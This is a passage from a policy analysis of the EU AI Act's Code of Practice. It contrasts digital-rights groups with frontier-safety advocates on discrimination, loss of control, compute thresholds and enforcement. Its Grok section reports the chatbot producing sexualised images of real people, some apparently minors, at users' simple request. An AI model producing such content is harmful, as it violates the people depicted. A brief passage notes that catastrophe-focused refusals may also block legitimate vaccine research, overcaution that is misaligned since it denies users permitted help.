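CAIDP complained that the third draft weakened the copyright safeguards for creators and made them ambiguous. Some of the draft's wording supports this. Companies that obtained data from others would only have to make "reasonable efforts" to find out whether the collectors had respected robots.txt, a file that lists what automated programs may copy from a website, and would not have to check individual works.

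The draft suggested that authors could also refuse the use of their work through metadata, information attached to a file. WITNESS feared that companies would turn to C2PA, a standard for recording where a picture or video came from and how it was edited. C2PA's designers had expressly excluded rights management from its purposes. Attaching such records can expose personal information, which matters to people who film abuses, and creators without the technical means would have less protection than others. The final copyright chapter still recognises signals other than robots.txt, so it does not rule out using C2PA. It also requires a contact point and a complaints procedure for rightholders, which WITNESS welcomed.

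### Environmental risk

No version of the code required companies to assess environmental risk. The final code includes it among the example risks that a company must consider but can rule out.

CDT Europe argued that the International AI Safety Report of 2025 had recognised environmental harm as a systemic risk. The Act's definition of systemic risk, however, requires a link to advanced capabilities. More capable models have generally taken more computing power, and so more electricity, to train. But the electricity does the same environmental damage if the finished model is mediocre, so on the drafters' strict reading the link is missing. The case for treating environmental harm as a systemic risk is therefore weaker than the case for treating discrimination as one.

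Elsewhere the code does treat environmental damage as a model developer's concern. If a model's involvement leads to serious environmental harm, the developer must report it within 15 days of learning of that involvement, even if the developer had ruled out the risk before release.

The form in the third draft had an entry for the energy used in training, in megawatt-hours. A company that could not estimate this figure because a supplier had withheld information could state what was missing instead. The form had no entry for water or minerals, which in 2024 EDRi's coalition had wanted the EU to address. It did have one for the computing power a model needs to answer requests, which matters because a popular model keeps using electricity long after training ends. *Key Considerations* proposed deleting that entry, arguing that the Act covers only computing power used in development.

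### Verdicts on the final text

WITNESS, which gave one of the fuller assessments by a rights group, found considerable progress since the third draft. It praised the clearer approach to systemic risk, the monitoring of models after release and the duty to cooperate with the AI Office. It thought companies would now find it harder to ignore certain risks.

WITNESS was too generous to the code on two points. It wrote that providers must produce detailed, publicly accessible documentation of a model's architecture and design choices. That documentation goes to authorities and, in part, to downstream firms, not to the public. WITNESS also welcomed what it called regular third-party audits, but regretted in the same text that the code lacked a stronger requirement for third-party evaluation. The criticism is more accurate, because companies must arrange outside tests before release unless an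 exception applies, and they need independent security reviews only if their own expertise is inadequate.

According to IAPP's summary, civil-society groups and safety advocates complained during the process that the drafters deferred too much to technology companies. The five MEPs thought the final code still narrowed the Act's scope and created legal uncertainty. The chairs of the safety chapter acknowledged difficult trade-offs but called it the best framework of its kind in the world. Both views can be right, because few comparable frameworks existed and the Act was expected to require more than the companies already did.

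WITNESS wanted civil society to take part in revising the code and supported a call to update its three chapters separately, almost as if they were three codes. Separate revisions would keep a dispute over copyright from delaying changes to the safety rules. The chairs suggested a review every two years, which would put the first in July 2027.

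## How did their priorities differ from those of frontier-safety advocates?

Digital-rights groups and frontier-safety advocates both wanted binding duties on developers of general-purpose models and outside testing of those models. They disagreed mainly about which harms developers should deal with first. That disagreement explains most of the others, such as whether the law should select models by computing power and what it should offer people a model has already harmed.

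| Question | Digital-rights groups | Frontier-safety advocates |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms come first? | Discrimination, loss of privacy, sexual images, exploitation of workers | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |
| Which models should the rules cover? | As many as possible, with a dispute over open models | Mainly the most powerful |
| Is computing power a good trigger? | Disputed; AlgorithmWatch thought it a poor guide to danger | Mostly yes |
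| Should outsiders test models? | Yes | Yes, and some wanted audits before training |
| What can affected people do? | Demand an explanation, complain, seek redress | Rarely discussed, apart from liability rules |
| Should development pause? | Mostly no | Some wanted a pause or a cap |

### The six-month pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training models larger than GPT-4 for six months. According to the Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the pause would not have affected other AI research or products already on the market. The Institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting AI experts, including Yoshua Bengio, who later chaired the Code of Practice group on technical measures.

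AlgorithmWatch refused to support the letter. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said that talk of systems getting out of control drew attention to "extremely unrealistic risks" and away from the damage models were already doing. AlgorithmWatch traced these fears to longtermism, which in its view neglects people alive today. Angela Müller objected to the pause itself, arguing that companies had already put billions into their models and that a break would not protect anyone from the effects those models were having. She also argued that it would help private interests without democratic legitimacy keep a monopoly on defining "ethical" AI.

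Several researchers whose work the letter cited also criticized it. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors replied through DAIR that the harms of AI were "real and present" and came from the people and companies using it, as quoted in PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. DAIR helped write the April 2023 recommendations that AlgorithmWatch offered as its alternative to the pause.

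The Institute had answered this kind of criticism on 31 March, before those recommendations came out. It named discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power and environmental damage as harms that also deserved work, and wrote, "These are not mutually exclusive challenges." It saw the pause partly as a way to build political support for regulation.

AlgorithmWatch was right about the pause's immediate effect. If the Lyon firm had built its CV tool on an existing model, the tool would have kept ranking women lower for all six months. Müller's worry about who would define safe or ethical AI also had some basis, since the Future of Life Institute's "central hope" was that the competing companies would use the time to coordinate among themselves. But AlgorithmWatch went too far in calling the letter's proposals "utterly unsuitable" for containing real risks. The letter also asked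 for oversight of highly capable systems, and the first recommendation in the Institute's *Policymaking In The Pause* was mandatory third-party auditing and certification for specific AI systems. Auditors could also check those systems for bias.

Both camps were divided over whether to stop development. In the week of the letter, CAIDP, which works on rights and democratic values, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases. Some frontier-safety advocates wanted much more than a six-month pause. In *Taking control*, a policy paper from the campaign group ControlAI, Miotti and Wasil (2023) proposed a global cap on the computing power used to train any AI system, and wanted developers to prove that a risky experiment was safe before running it. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, later recommended a ban on developing long-term planning agents until developers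 knew how to control them fully. The Future Society focused instead on tiered rules for general-purpose AI. The AI Act does not include a pause, a licensing requirement or a cap on computing power.

### The campaigns of November 2023

When France, Germany and Italy proposed self-regulation, frontier-safety advocates opposed it with many of the same arguments as digital-rights groups. But the Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* began with the Institute's own main concern, arguing that few other products can give people instructions for making malware, building weapons or spreading pathogens, so regulating only the finished product was not enough. The Institute compared the three governments' reasoning to the slogan that guns don't kill people, people do. It replied that restricting how a technology is developed and distributed can save lives even if the technology falls into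 the wrong hands.

AlgorithmWatch or Mozilla could have made most of the Institute's remaining arguments. The Institute wrote that biases in the training data lead to more discrimination whatever the makers of the final product do. This slightly overstates the problem, since the later hiring experiment showed that a capable engineer can remove much of the bias from an open model. The Institute also argued that developers would have little reason to build in safeguards if downstream firms carried the burden, and noted that the European Digital SME Alliance had raised the same point on behalf of 45,000 enterprises. On voluntary codes, it recalled that the Commission had been unable to stop X, formerly Twitter, from leaving the EU's code on disinformation.

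The Institute's criticism of model cards was sharper than most of what the rights groups wrote that month. Google researchers had introduced the cards in 2019 and companies already used them widely, so requiring them would change little. The cards also rest on the developer's own judgement, and the Institute observed that documenting a bias does not effectively reduce it. Yet it praised the technical documentation in Parliament's text, which is open to the same objection, as "a comprehensive solution". Independent testing, which the Institute also wanted, could at least have shown whether the developer's account was true.

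The case for regulating model developers is different for weapons than for bias. Someone who wants help with a pathogen can go straight to the developer's own chatbot, so there may be no downstream firm or employer to regulate, and the user is already prepared to break the law. If a CV-screening tool is biased, the law can put duties on the firm that built it and the employer that uses it, as well as the model's developer. This probably helps explain why the rules for models were central for frontier-safety advocates, while EDRi's coalition gave them one demand in eighteen.

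ControlAI campaigned on the same question in November and December. Its *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* warned that an exemption would leave "the most powerful and dangerous AI unregulated". It added that small businesses would face an enormous regulatory burden and would be entirely liable for harm caused by the models they had built on. That was an exaggeration, as was the claim that the three governments' plan would shift all the costs to smaller firms. Still, the campaign asked for far less than the global cap in Miotti and Wasil's paper a month earlier, and small firms could support it without believing that AI might cause human extinction.

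ControlAI lists the defeat of the exemption as its own achievement. It may have contributed by drawing media attention to the issue. But Parliament's negotiators had rejected self-regulation at the outset, and many other groups were lobbying for the same result.

### Speculative and demonstrated harm

CDT Europe stated the disagreement most plainly in its December 2024 comments on the first draft of the Code. The drafters had put cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction at the top of their list of risks and discrimination at the bottom. CDT Europe wrote that "this prioritization is backwards." It saw no clear evidence that current or imminent models made such attacks much more likely than existing technology did, while a large body of research had found bias in general-purpose models. It considered "loss of control" still too vaguely defined to test for. It wanted the drafters to start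 the list with the least speculative risks or state that the order was random.

CDT Europe also wanted the draft's discrimination entry to cover more than "large-scale illegal" discrimination. It feared that "large-scale" would lead developers to neglect small minorities, and that "illegal" would exclude disadvantages, such as poverty, that equality law does not fully cover.

CDT Europe also argued that precautions against catastrophe can restrict people's rights. A model that refuses to help with biological weapons research may also refuse to help with vaccine research, because the two can look much alike. Political campaigns try to persuade people, and voters disagree about what counts as disinformation. CDT Europe therefore wanted narrower definitions and, where possible, safeguards based on how people behave rather than what they write. It applied the same caution to its own demands,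 warning that crude filters against sexual abuse images could block sex education material.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, likewise complained of an "over-representation of remote and speculative risks" in its *EU AI Act*. It attributed this to some large developers' definitions, which it thought shut out smaller organisations.

Frontier-safety advocates judged the Code quite differently. Henry Papadatos, who had commented on the drafts, wrote two days after publication that the four compulsory risks were a significant improvement on company practice. In AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), he identified other gaps:

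- The Code does not cover models that a company trains and uses only for its own research.
- Companies can decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable.
- Enforcement depends on the Commission's political will and resources.
- Fines may not deter companies that already spend far more than they earn.

Digital-rights groups shared his concern about companies' discretion, but he did not mention how the Code treats discrimination or privacy. His first point shows how the type of harm a group worries about affects the rules it wants. A model that escapes its developer's control might do damage before anyone outside the company has used it, but a model can't harm the job applicant in the recruitment example until somebody puts it into a product.

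CDT Europe's demand for evidence works well for discrimination, because researchers can count how often a model rejects equally qualified people, but less well for rare disasters. If a developer waits for clear evidence that a model can help start an epidemic, the evidence may come too late. CDT Europe's view of cyberattacks is also out of date, because models have become much better at finding weaknesses in computer systems since 2024. Its criticism of what the list left out was stronger, because the drafters could have added privacy and sexual abuse images without playing down any other risk.

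### Computing power as a trigger

In its answers on the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute wrote that most researchers considered the computing power used in training a good proxy for how powerful a model is. That November, AlgorithmWatch argued that a model's size is a poor indicator of its danger. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the Institute was describing what a model can do, while AlgorithmWatch was describing how people are affected when others use it.

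The two camps also wanted supervisors to act at different times. In its *FLI response to CAIS Statement on AI Risk* (2023), the Future of Life Institute asked for audits of a developer's safety and security plans before any large training run. At that stage there is no model to test and no users to count, so planned computing power is one of the few things an auditor can measure. Someone concerned about discrimination can wait until the model exists and then ask how many employers use it. The final law uses both measures, but only computing power brings a model into the stricter tier automatically.

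The Centre for Future Generations supported regulating models trained with 10^25 operations or more as high-risk. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter have since suggested raising the Act's threshold to 10^26. SaferAI's founder noted in a talk, *The EU Code of Practice*, that this would substantially reduce the number of models the AI Office has to deal with (Campos, 2025).

By the usual estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters now crosses the threshold at about 17 trillion training tokens. If the threshold were raised to 10^26 floating-point operations, the model would cross it at about 167 trillion. A regulator checking whether models could help people make weapons would miss little by ignoring weaker models. But the Lyon firm may well choose a cheaper model for its CV tool. If that model fell below the new threshold, its developer would no longer have to consider discrimination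 under the Code's safety chapter, unless the Commission put the model in the stricter tier for another reason, such as its reach.

The Code's lighter treatment of models that are safer than one a company has already assessed raises a similar difficulty. Campos used Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku as an example. If the company shows that Opus, the largest, is safe and gives the other two similar safeguards, it has little more to do for them. This makes sense for dangerous knowledge, because smaller models usually have less of it. But a small model can be just as biased as a large one, and employers may run far more CVs through it because it is cheaper.

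Support for tiers did not exactly follow the division between the camps. The Future Society's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* proposed a tiered system for general-purpose AI in September 2023, two months after Open Future and EleutherAI proposed one to protect small open-source projects. The Future of Life Institute defended Parliament's documentation duties for foundation models of any size.

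### How much risk is acceptable?

Both camps distrusted companies' assessments of their own models. Papadatos welcomed the Code's rule on external evaluators because it addressed the problem of companies "grading their own homework". WITNESS had complained in March 2025 that the third draft moved away from third-party evaluation as the default. Homo Digitalis said in its answer to the 2024 consultation that independent assessors should help decide which risks were unacceptable, and that companies should publish the results of their assessments.

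Papadatos hoped that regulators would eventually set the limits themselves, citing American aviation, where the authorities accept less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Homo Digitalis also asked for clear benchmarks for unacceptable risk, but a limit on how often failures may happen is harder to apply to rights, because an employer who unlawfully rejects a woman cannot defend itself by showing that it rarely does so.

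In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, an AlgorithmWatch position paper, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) state the general principle that, in a rights-based approach, benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh the violation of a basic right. This is a persuasive standard for judging an employer's decision, but a developer still needs a limit on bias for deciding when to release a model, because no known method removes bias entirely. In the hiring experiment, even the corrected models treated groups slightly differently.

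The camps also disagree about putting numbers on risk. Campos praised the Code for making companies estimate how likely serious harm is, even if only within a wide range. A company might say that the chance of someone using its model to kill more than a thousand people is between 1 and 10 percent. Loi and colleagues distrust such figures when they rest on personal judgement about events that have never happened. They contrast these estimates with frequencies observed in repeated trials, such as coin tosses.

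This distinction favours the rights groups' subject, because a tester can send a model thousands of CVs and measure how differently it treats men and women. An estimate of catastrophic misuse still has some value. Campos also wanted companies to describe the scenarios behind their thresholds, so that critics could say exactly which step they doubted. But he expected the public not to see the estimates at first, so this would be less useful to critics outside government.

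They also disagreed about who should take part in such judgements. Campos called the drafting of the Code "a highly expert-driven process" and thought this was key to its success, since few people knew much about managing the risks of the most advanced models. Loi and colleagues warned against "elite-driven technical solutions" and wanted the communities that AI affects to have a say. Specialists are probably indispensable for testing whether a model helps with making a biological weapon, but they have no special authority to decide how much unfairness job applicants should put up with.

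### What people could do after a harm

Digital-rights groups gave prominence to rights for affected people, which frontier-safety advocates almost entirely left out of their programmes. The Future of Life Institute had supported the EU's proposed directive on AI liability, but its November 2023 case for regulating models did not include a right to an explanation or a right to complain. The omission is understandable for the harms it feared most, because compensation is of little use after a catastrophe. But these rights may be the only part of the law that a job applicant assessed by an AI system ever uses.

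Homo Digitalis wanted the Code to refer to the risk that a model infringes rights rather than the risk that it causes harm, because the EU's Court of Justice does not require proof of harm to find a violation. It also argued that if harm were the test, a developer could claim that its design did not cause the harm. Someone without access to the documentation, or the expertise to read it, could hardly show otherwise.

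Frontier-safety advocates also wanted companies to bear a burden of proof, but at an earlier stage. In May 2023 the Future of Life Institute proposed a licensing system that would require developers to prove that a powerful system was suitable for use. AlgorithmWatch's September 2023 programme proposed putting a burden of proof on companies once somebody had plausibly suffered harm. The two rules would have worked well together, but the AI Act contains neither.

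### Three joint letters

Digital-rights groups and frontier-safety advocates first acted together on general-purpose AI in October 2022, when the Future of Life Institute and The Future Society signed a letter in which EDRi, Access Now and others asked for high-risk duties on all providers. A year later, the Institute signed Avaaz's letter against self-regulation. In doing so, it also supported a demand about fundamental rights impact assessments, which do little to prevent the catastrophes it worries about.

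The March 2025 letter, which The Future Society and Pour Demain signed, is better evidence of cooperation because it was about the rights groups' complaint over the third draft. Two passages in the full text, which CDT published, show what each camp could gain. The signatories objected that independent assessors would examine only the risks a developer had identified, which weakens outside scrutiny of any risk. They also noted that the draft covered loss of control but left out rights. They did not ask the drafters to remove loss of control or give it less weight.

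The Future of Life Institute and SaferAI did not sign, and neither did EDRi, Access Now or AlgorithmWatch. The alliance therefore consisted mainly of organisations working on the text of the Code, and is not evidence that the two camps had settled their differences.

Frontier-safety advocates also made similar complaints about the companies. In a June 2025 article on privileged access, Oueslati, who worked for The Future Society, and Nemitz accused leading American firms of seeking a watered-down Code. In July a representative of the Future of Life Institute co-wrote *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* for Tech Policy Press. The article described the Code as already "substantially weakened" and cited civil-society organisations' concern about industry's influence. It nevertheless rejected industry's claim that the Code was not ready, and preferred a weakened Code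 on time to more delay.

### Did loss of control displace discrimination?

Loss of control and discrimination had both been on the compulsory list of risks for four months when the third draft kept the first there and moved the second to the optional list. The drafters therefore did not need to remove one to make room for the other, which is evidence against a simple trade between the two agendas.

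There is also no sign that frontier-safety organisations asked for the change, and two of them publicly opposed it. Google and Microsoft did ask for it, and it suited the drafters, who wanted to build on companies' existing safety frameworks.

The wish to follow existing practice does not fully explain the drafters' choices, however. Papadatos found that no company's framework fully covered the four compulsory risks either. Anthropic's omitted manipulation, and Meta's omitted loss of control. If the drafters had cared only about easy compliance, they could have made those two risks optional too. Instead, they asked companies to go beyond existing practice on both, but not on discrimination. They must have thought that manipulation and loss of control mattered more than discrimination, or at least fitted the Act's definition better.

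The drafters' professional backgrounds may have contributed to discrimination becoming optional in March 2025. Campos describes the nine people who led the work on safety as experts in AI risk management, and several came from institutions that specialise in the most advanced models. They had also written the first two drafts, so their backgrounds cannot by themselves explain the change. But people who have spent years on catastrophic risk may naturally read "systemic risk" as a risk that only the most capable models pose. The frontier-safety agenda probably had this indirect effect, while the more immediate causes were probably pressure from companies and the wish to get them to sign.

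CDT Europe argued in 2024 that the two agendas also compete for developers' time, because work on speculative risks leaves less time for demonstrated ones. It was especially concerned about small companies and open-source projects. The argument is weak for the largest developers, since checking a model for bias with pairs of CVs that differ only in the candidate's name costs very little compared with training it.

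The final Code has room for both agendas, but the AI Office has limited attention and has to decide what to check first. If the Commission adopts the enforcement priorities that the chairs recommended in July 2025, its inspectors will probably spend their time on weapons and loss of control.

### Closer on risks, further apart on principles

By September 2025 AlgorithmWatch had softened its position on long-term danger. In 2023 it had called warnings about the end of humanity "devoid of any foundation", but Loi and colleagues, including Müller and Spielkamp, now wrote that it took both long-term and current risks seriously. They also accepted that Anthropic and OpenAI were right to prioritise tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. That is close to the frontier-safety position on one of the four compulsory risks.

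They were much less conciliatory about the thinking behind that position, and described the two perspectives as "structurally at odds". They objected mainly to how longtermists calculate value. Suppose the future could hold a trillion people, and some measure would reduce the chance of extinction by one percentage point. The expected value of that measure is ten billion lives, more than everyone now alive. No policy against discrimination in hiring could compete with it, however uncertain the one percentage point may be. As long as longtermists calculate this way, Loi and colleagues argue, they cannot treat present harms as comparably important.

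This is a serious objection to that form of longtermism, but it applies poorly to the campaigns over the AI Act. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute defended the rules for models by pointing to malware, weapons and biased training data, none of which requires an appeal to future generations. People can also fear a catastrophe because it would harm those alive today.

Two of the paper's other criticisms fit even less well. Loi and colleagues say that talk of superintelligence treats its arrival as inevitable, but a group that calls for a pause must believe people can stop it. They also say that longtermist ethics focuses on risks that do not threaten AI companies' business models. That may be true of research grants, but licensing or a global cap on computing power would threaten those business models more than almost anything the digital-rights groups have proposed.

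One argument in the paper could bring the camps closer. Human rights violations may weaken democracies, which may then be unable to cooperate against a threat to everyone's survival. Loi and colleagues admit that these links need empirical research. If they hold, someone concerned only about extinction would also have a reason to care about human rights violations.

Among frontier-safety advocates, the Future of Life Institute has taken up more of the subjects that concern digital-rights groups. In February 2026 its president, Max Tegmark, said that safety and basic rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy". In March it announced work with Florida's state agencies on harm from AI companion apps, and in September it co-sponsored a forum on autonomous weapons with the UN's human rights office. None of this concerned the EU's rules for models. ControlAI has moved in the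 opposite direction. Its main campaign since March 2025 has been about superintelligence and the risk of human extinction, a subject that AlgorithmWatch says gets far too much attention.

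## Have the groups' warnings about a voluntary code been borne out?

The warnings have partly come true. Companies chose which parts of the Code of Practice to sign, and in early 2026 one signatory's chatbot produced sexualised images of real people on a huge scale. But the Commission can now enforce the legal duties behind the Code against any developer, and the first two companies it is preparing to investigate both signed.

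Avaaz and others gave the original warning in 2023, when three governments wanted codes of conduct instead of binding duties. Nobody can test that warning directly, because the final law made the duties binding. But events since July 2025 can be used to test three narrower predictions about the Code: that companies would pick what suited them, that risks to people's rights would go unassessed, and that enforcement would be weak.

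### Who signed and who refused

About 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety chapter.

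Meta refused to sign the code, and no Chinese developer is on the list of signatories. Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek are both known for models that anyone can download, which a small firm such as the one in Lyon might choose to save money.

xAI explained its choice in a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). It supported the part on safety, but considered other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an over-reach. This is exactly the picking and choosing that the critics expected, although xAI kept the longest and most demanding chapter and rejected the two lighter ones.

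Although Meta refused to sign the Code, the AI Act still requires it to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. But Meta has not committed to the Code's more specific measures, such as outside tests before release or answering a downstream firm's questions within 14 days.

Companies also had a reason to sign. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. If signing was the easier option, Meta's refusal suggests that at least one large developer saw the Code as more than a formality.

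### Do companies assess risks to rights?

The most important evidence is confidential because only the AI Office receives developers' full model reports. Outsiders therefore usually cannot see whether a company listed discrimination as a possible risk and then ruled it out.

The documents that companies publish voluntarily provide mixed evidence. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, a report published with the model in August 2025, includes a standard test of social bias. The test describes a short scene with two people from different groups and checks whether the model relies on a stereotype when the text does not settle the answer. The card also reports how reliably the model refuses requests for sexual content about minors and for personal data.

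OpenAI does look at some of these harms. But the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, tracked only three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A company can therefore measure bias without setting a level at which it would hold a model back. A simple bias test can also miss a lot, as the hiring experiment by Karvonen and Marks showed.

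Campaigners had already complained in March 2025 that most companies' frameworks neglected human rights. Eight months after the Code was published, Seck and Maier (2026), two members of CDT Europe's staff, returned to the subject in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*. They wrote that developers must consider sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images but may decide for themselves whether to include them among the risks they assess and mitigate. This is a fair description of the Code, but it slightly overstates developers' freedom, because a company must interpret the Code's list of risks in good faith and justify its decision to the AI Office. Seck and Maier also criticise the rules without naming a company that used this freedom to leave the risk out.

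The prediction that rights risks would go unassessed is too sweeping for companies that publish bias tests. Only the companies and the AI Office know whether any company treats discrimination as a systemic risk, with a limit it has to respect.

### Grok and the sexualised images

xAI's chatbot, Grok, is part of X, the social network, and both belong to the same corporate group. In December 2025, more and more users of X asked Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. AI Forensics, one of the non-profits that signed Avaaz's letter in 2023, collected 20,000 images that Grok generated on X between 25 December and 1 January, without filtering them by subject. According to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), 53 percent showed people in minimal clothing, and 81 percent of those people were women. Two percent of the images showed people who appeared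 to be under 18, though not all of them were undressed. Users did not have to trick the chatbot, since a simple request to put a woman in a bikini was enough.

EDRi (2026) put the total at more than 3 million sexual images in 11 days, or about 190 a minute. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) reports at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. These totals are estimates, but nobody has seriously disputed that the abuse was widespread.

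On 9 January X restricted image generation to paying subscribers. By the middle of the month, the share of images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to less than 10 percent. AI Forensics found that Grok's separate website and app were producing far more explicit material, and on 20 January people could still use Grok to sexualise images of individuals. The difference suggests that the company had fixed the product on X but not the underlying model. This gives some support to the Code drafters' view that the makers of finished products could deal with such harms better, but little to their argument that model developers could therefore leave the risk aside, because here one corporate group controlled the model, the chatbot and the platform.

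On 26 January the European Commission opened a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions, and whether X sent the Commission a special risk report before introducing them. Seck and Maier also mention investigations under the GDPR. The Commission's announcement does not refer to the AI Act.

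| Law | What it can reach in this case | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Grok as part of X | Investigation since 26 January, no outcome yet |
| GDPR | Use of people's personal data | Investigations opened |
| AI Act, duties of model developers | The model behind Grok on X and behind the separate app | No known use |
| AI Act, new ban on such systems | Chatbots and apps that make the images | In force since 2 December |

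AI Forensics noted that xAI, by signing the code's safety chapter, had committed to considering the risks of child sexual abuse material and intimate images. It asked the AI Office to investigate whether xAI had kept that commitment, and to decide whether Grok's reach through X put it in the stricter tier of the general-purpose AI rules. There is no public sign that the AI Office did either.

Several legal obstacles help explain this. AI Forensics wrote that the AI Office could open an investigation based on xAI's commitments, but the European Commission could not enforce model developers' duties until August 2026. The model's release date could also matter, because developers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply. Signing the safety chapter does not prove that xAI's model is in the stricter tier, because the Commission also lets companies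 without such a model sign it.

The AI Act itself contains another obstacle. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, points to a recital under which general-purpose models embedded in very large platforms fall under the risk-management rules of the Digital Services Act. It also presumes that the developer then meets the corresponding duties under the AI Act, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the Digital Services Act does not cover. The Commission therefore had good reason to start with the Digital Services Act for Grok on X. But AI Forensics pointed out that this law does not currently cover Grok's own website and app. The AI Act's rules for models could have filled that gap, because they apply to the model wherever the company offers it.

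xAI's commitment under the voluntary Code did not prevent the abuse. Either the company never properly considered the risk, or it considered it and released the feature anyway. But X's binding duty to assess the same kind of risk did not prevent the abuse either. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act mentioned Grok. One described the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" that the company had under control.

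The Grok case is therefore weak evidence that voluntary commitments are worse than legal duties. It is stronger evidence against letting companies decide which of their products and risks to examine, which both regimes allowed in practice. In 2023 Avaaz had cited the Digital Services Act as proof that platforms change when the law requires it. More than ten months after the Commission opened its investigation, Vergnolle was still asking whether the investigation would have any meaningful consequences.

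EDRi welcomed the investigation on the day it began but called it late. It wanted binding orders requiring X to build safeguards into the chatbot, checks by independent bodies before any further deployment, and a dissuasive fine if the Commission confirmed a violation. EDRi mentioned the AI Act only as one of several laws the EU should not weaken, and made no demand under the rules for model developers.

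### A new ban, aimed at products

The scandal did change the AI Act. In January Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the Commission was considering an explicit ban on such images, the European Newsroom reported. A coalition of 57 MEPs supported the ban, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026), and Parliament and Council added it to the Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments they were already negotiating.

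The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced. It covers AI systems that create child sexual abuse material, or realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activities without explicit consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). That is more than twice the maximum for model developers who breach their duties.

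A general chatbot can fall under the ban even if nobody designed it to make such images. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm note, explains that the ban also applies where the images are foreseeable and reproducible and the company lacks reasonable, proportionate and effective safeguards. Grok as it worked in December 2025 would probably have been covered for its most explicit images. But Seck and Maier had warned in March that many of the pictures on X, such as those of women in bikinis, might fall outside a ban limited to images showing intimate parts, and the final wording has that limit. They had also asked that companies explain their safeguards in enough detail for outside technologists to test them, since companies can interpret "effective" differently.

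The ban applies to systems, so it does not require a model's developer to look for sexual images in the training data or to test the model before others build on it. Those tasks still depend on the general duties and, for signatories, on the Code.

Enforcement of the ban may also be uneven. In late November, 81 MEPs complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia did not yet have a proper framework for enforcing it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). This should matter less for Grok, which the AI Office can supervise directly, than for a small nudification app built on someone else's model.

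### The campaign against reopening the law

The groups were also trying to keep the AI Act as it was. In early July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Siemens, Philips, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause on the rules for high-risk systems and on the duties for general-purpose models, which were about to begin. They argued that companies needed time to comply and that the EU should simplify the rules first.

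More than 50 organisations, including Access Now, CDT Europe and the consumer organisation BEUC, answered in a letter to Virkkunen on 9 July. Euronews' *Privacy, consumer groups warn against delays and backtracking on AI Act* (2025) quotes their objection that simplification should not become deregulation, "especially in the absence of credible evidence" that it was necessary. The companies had a point about the timing, since the Code appeared only the day after this letter, three weeks before the duties for models began. Those duties still took effect on schedule, on 2 August 2025. The groups got what they wanted on this question, although the Commission had its own reasons not to suspend a law just as it began to apply.

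They were less successful with the rest of the Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI. It argued, mainly on practical grounds, that companies could not follow the high-risk rules until technical standards were ready, and that some duties overlapped with other laws or produced paperwork of little use. The summary of the proposal on IPEX, a platform where the EU's parliaments exchange documents, also lists a measure to bring many systems built on general-purpose models under the AI Office. A company such as OpenAI or Google would then deal with one supervisor instead of authorities in 27 countries.

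Before the trilogue in spring 2026, 40 organisations, including EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, ARTICLE 19 and Liberties, signed Amnesty International's *Safeguard the AI Act*, a letter asking Parliament and the Council to reject the whole package. They complained that the Commission had produced no impact assessment and had not consulted the public adequately. Their objections to the package's content concerned high-risk systems and the bodies that protect fundamental rights, and the letter does not mention general-purpose models.

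Parliament adopted the package on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). It delayed the high-risk rules, so the groups lost the main argument. On general-purpose AI, however, none of the changes Orrick describes weakens the core duties of model developers, and several give the regulator or the public more:

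- The AI Office alone supervises most AI systems whose maker, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. It also supervises systems inside very large platforms and search engines. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions, such as AI used in law enforcement and some other high-risk systems.
- The AI Office can inspect these companies remotely or on site, and it receives their reports of serious incidents.
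- Developers of models as well as systems may process sensitive data, such as people's ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.
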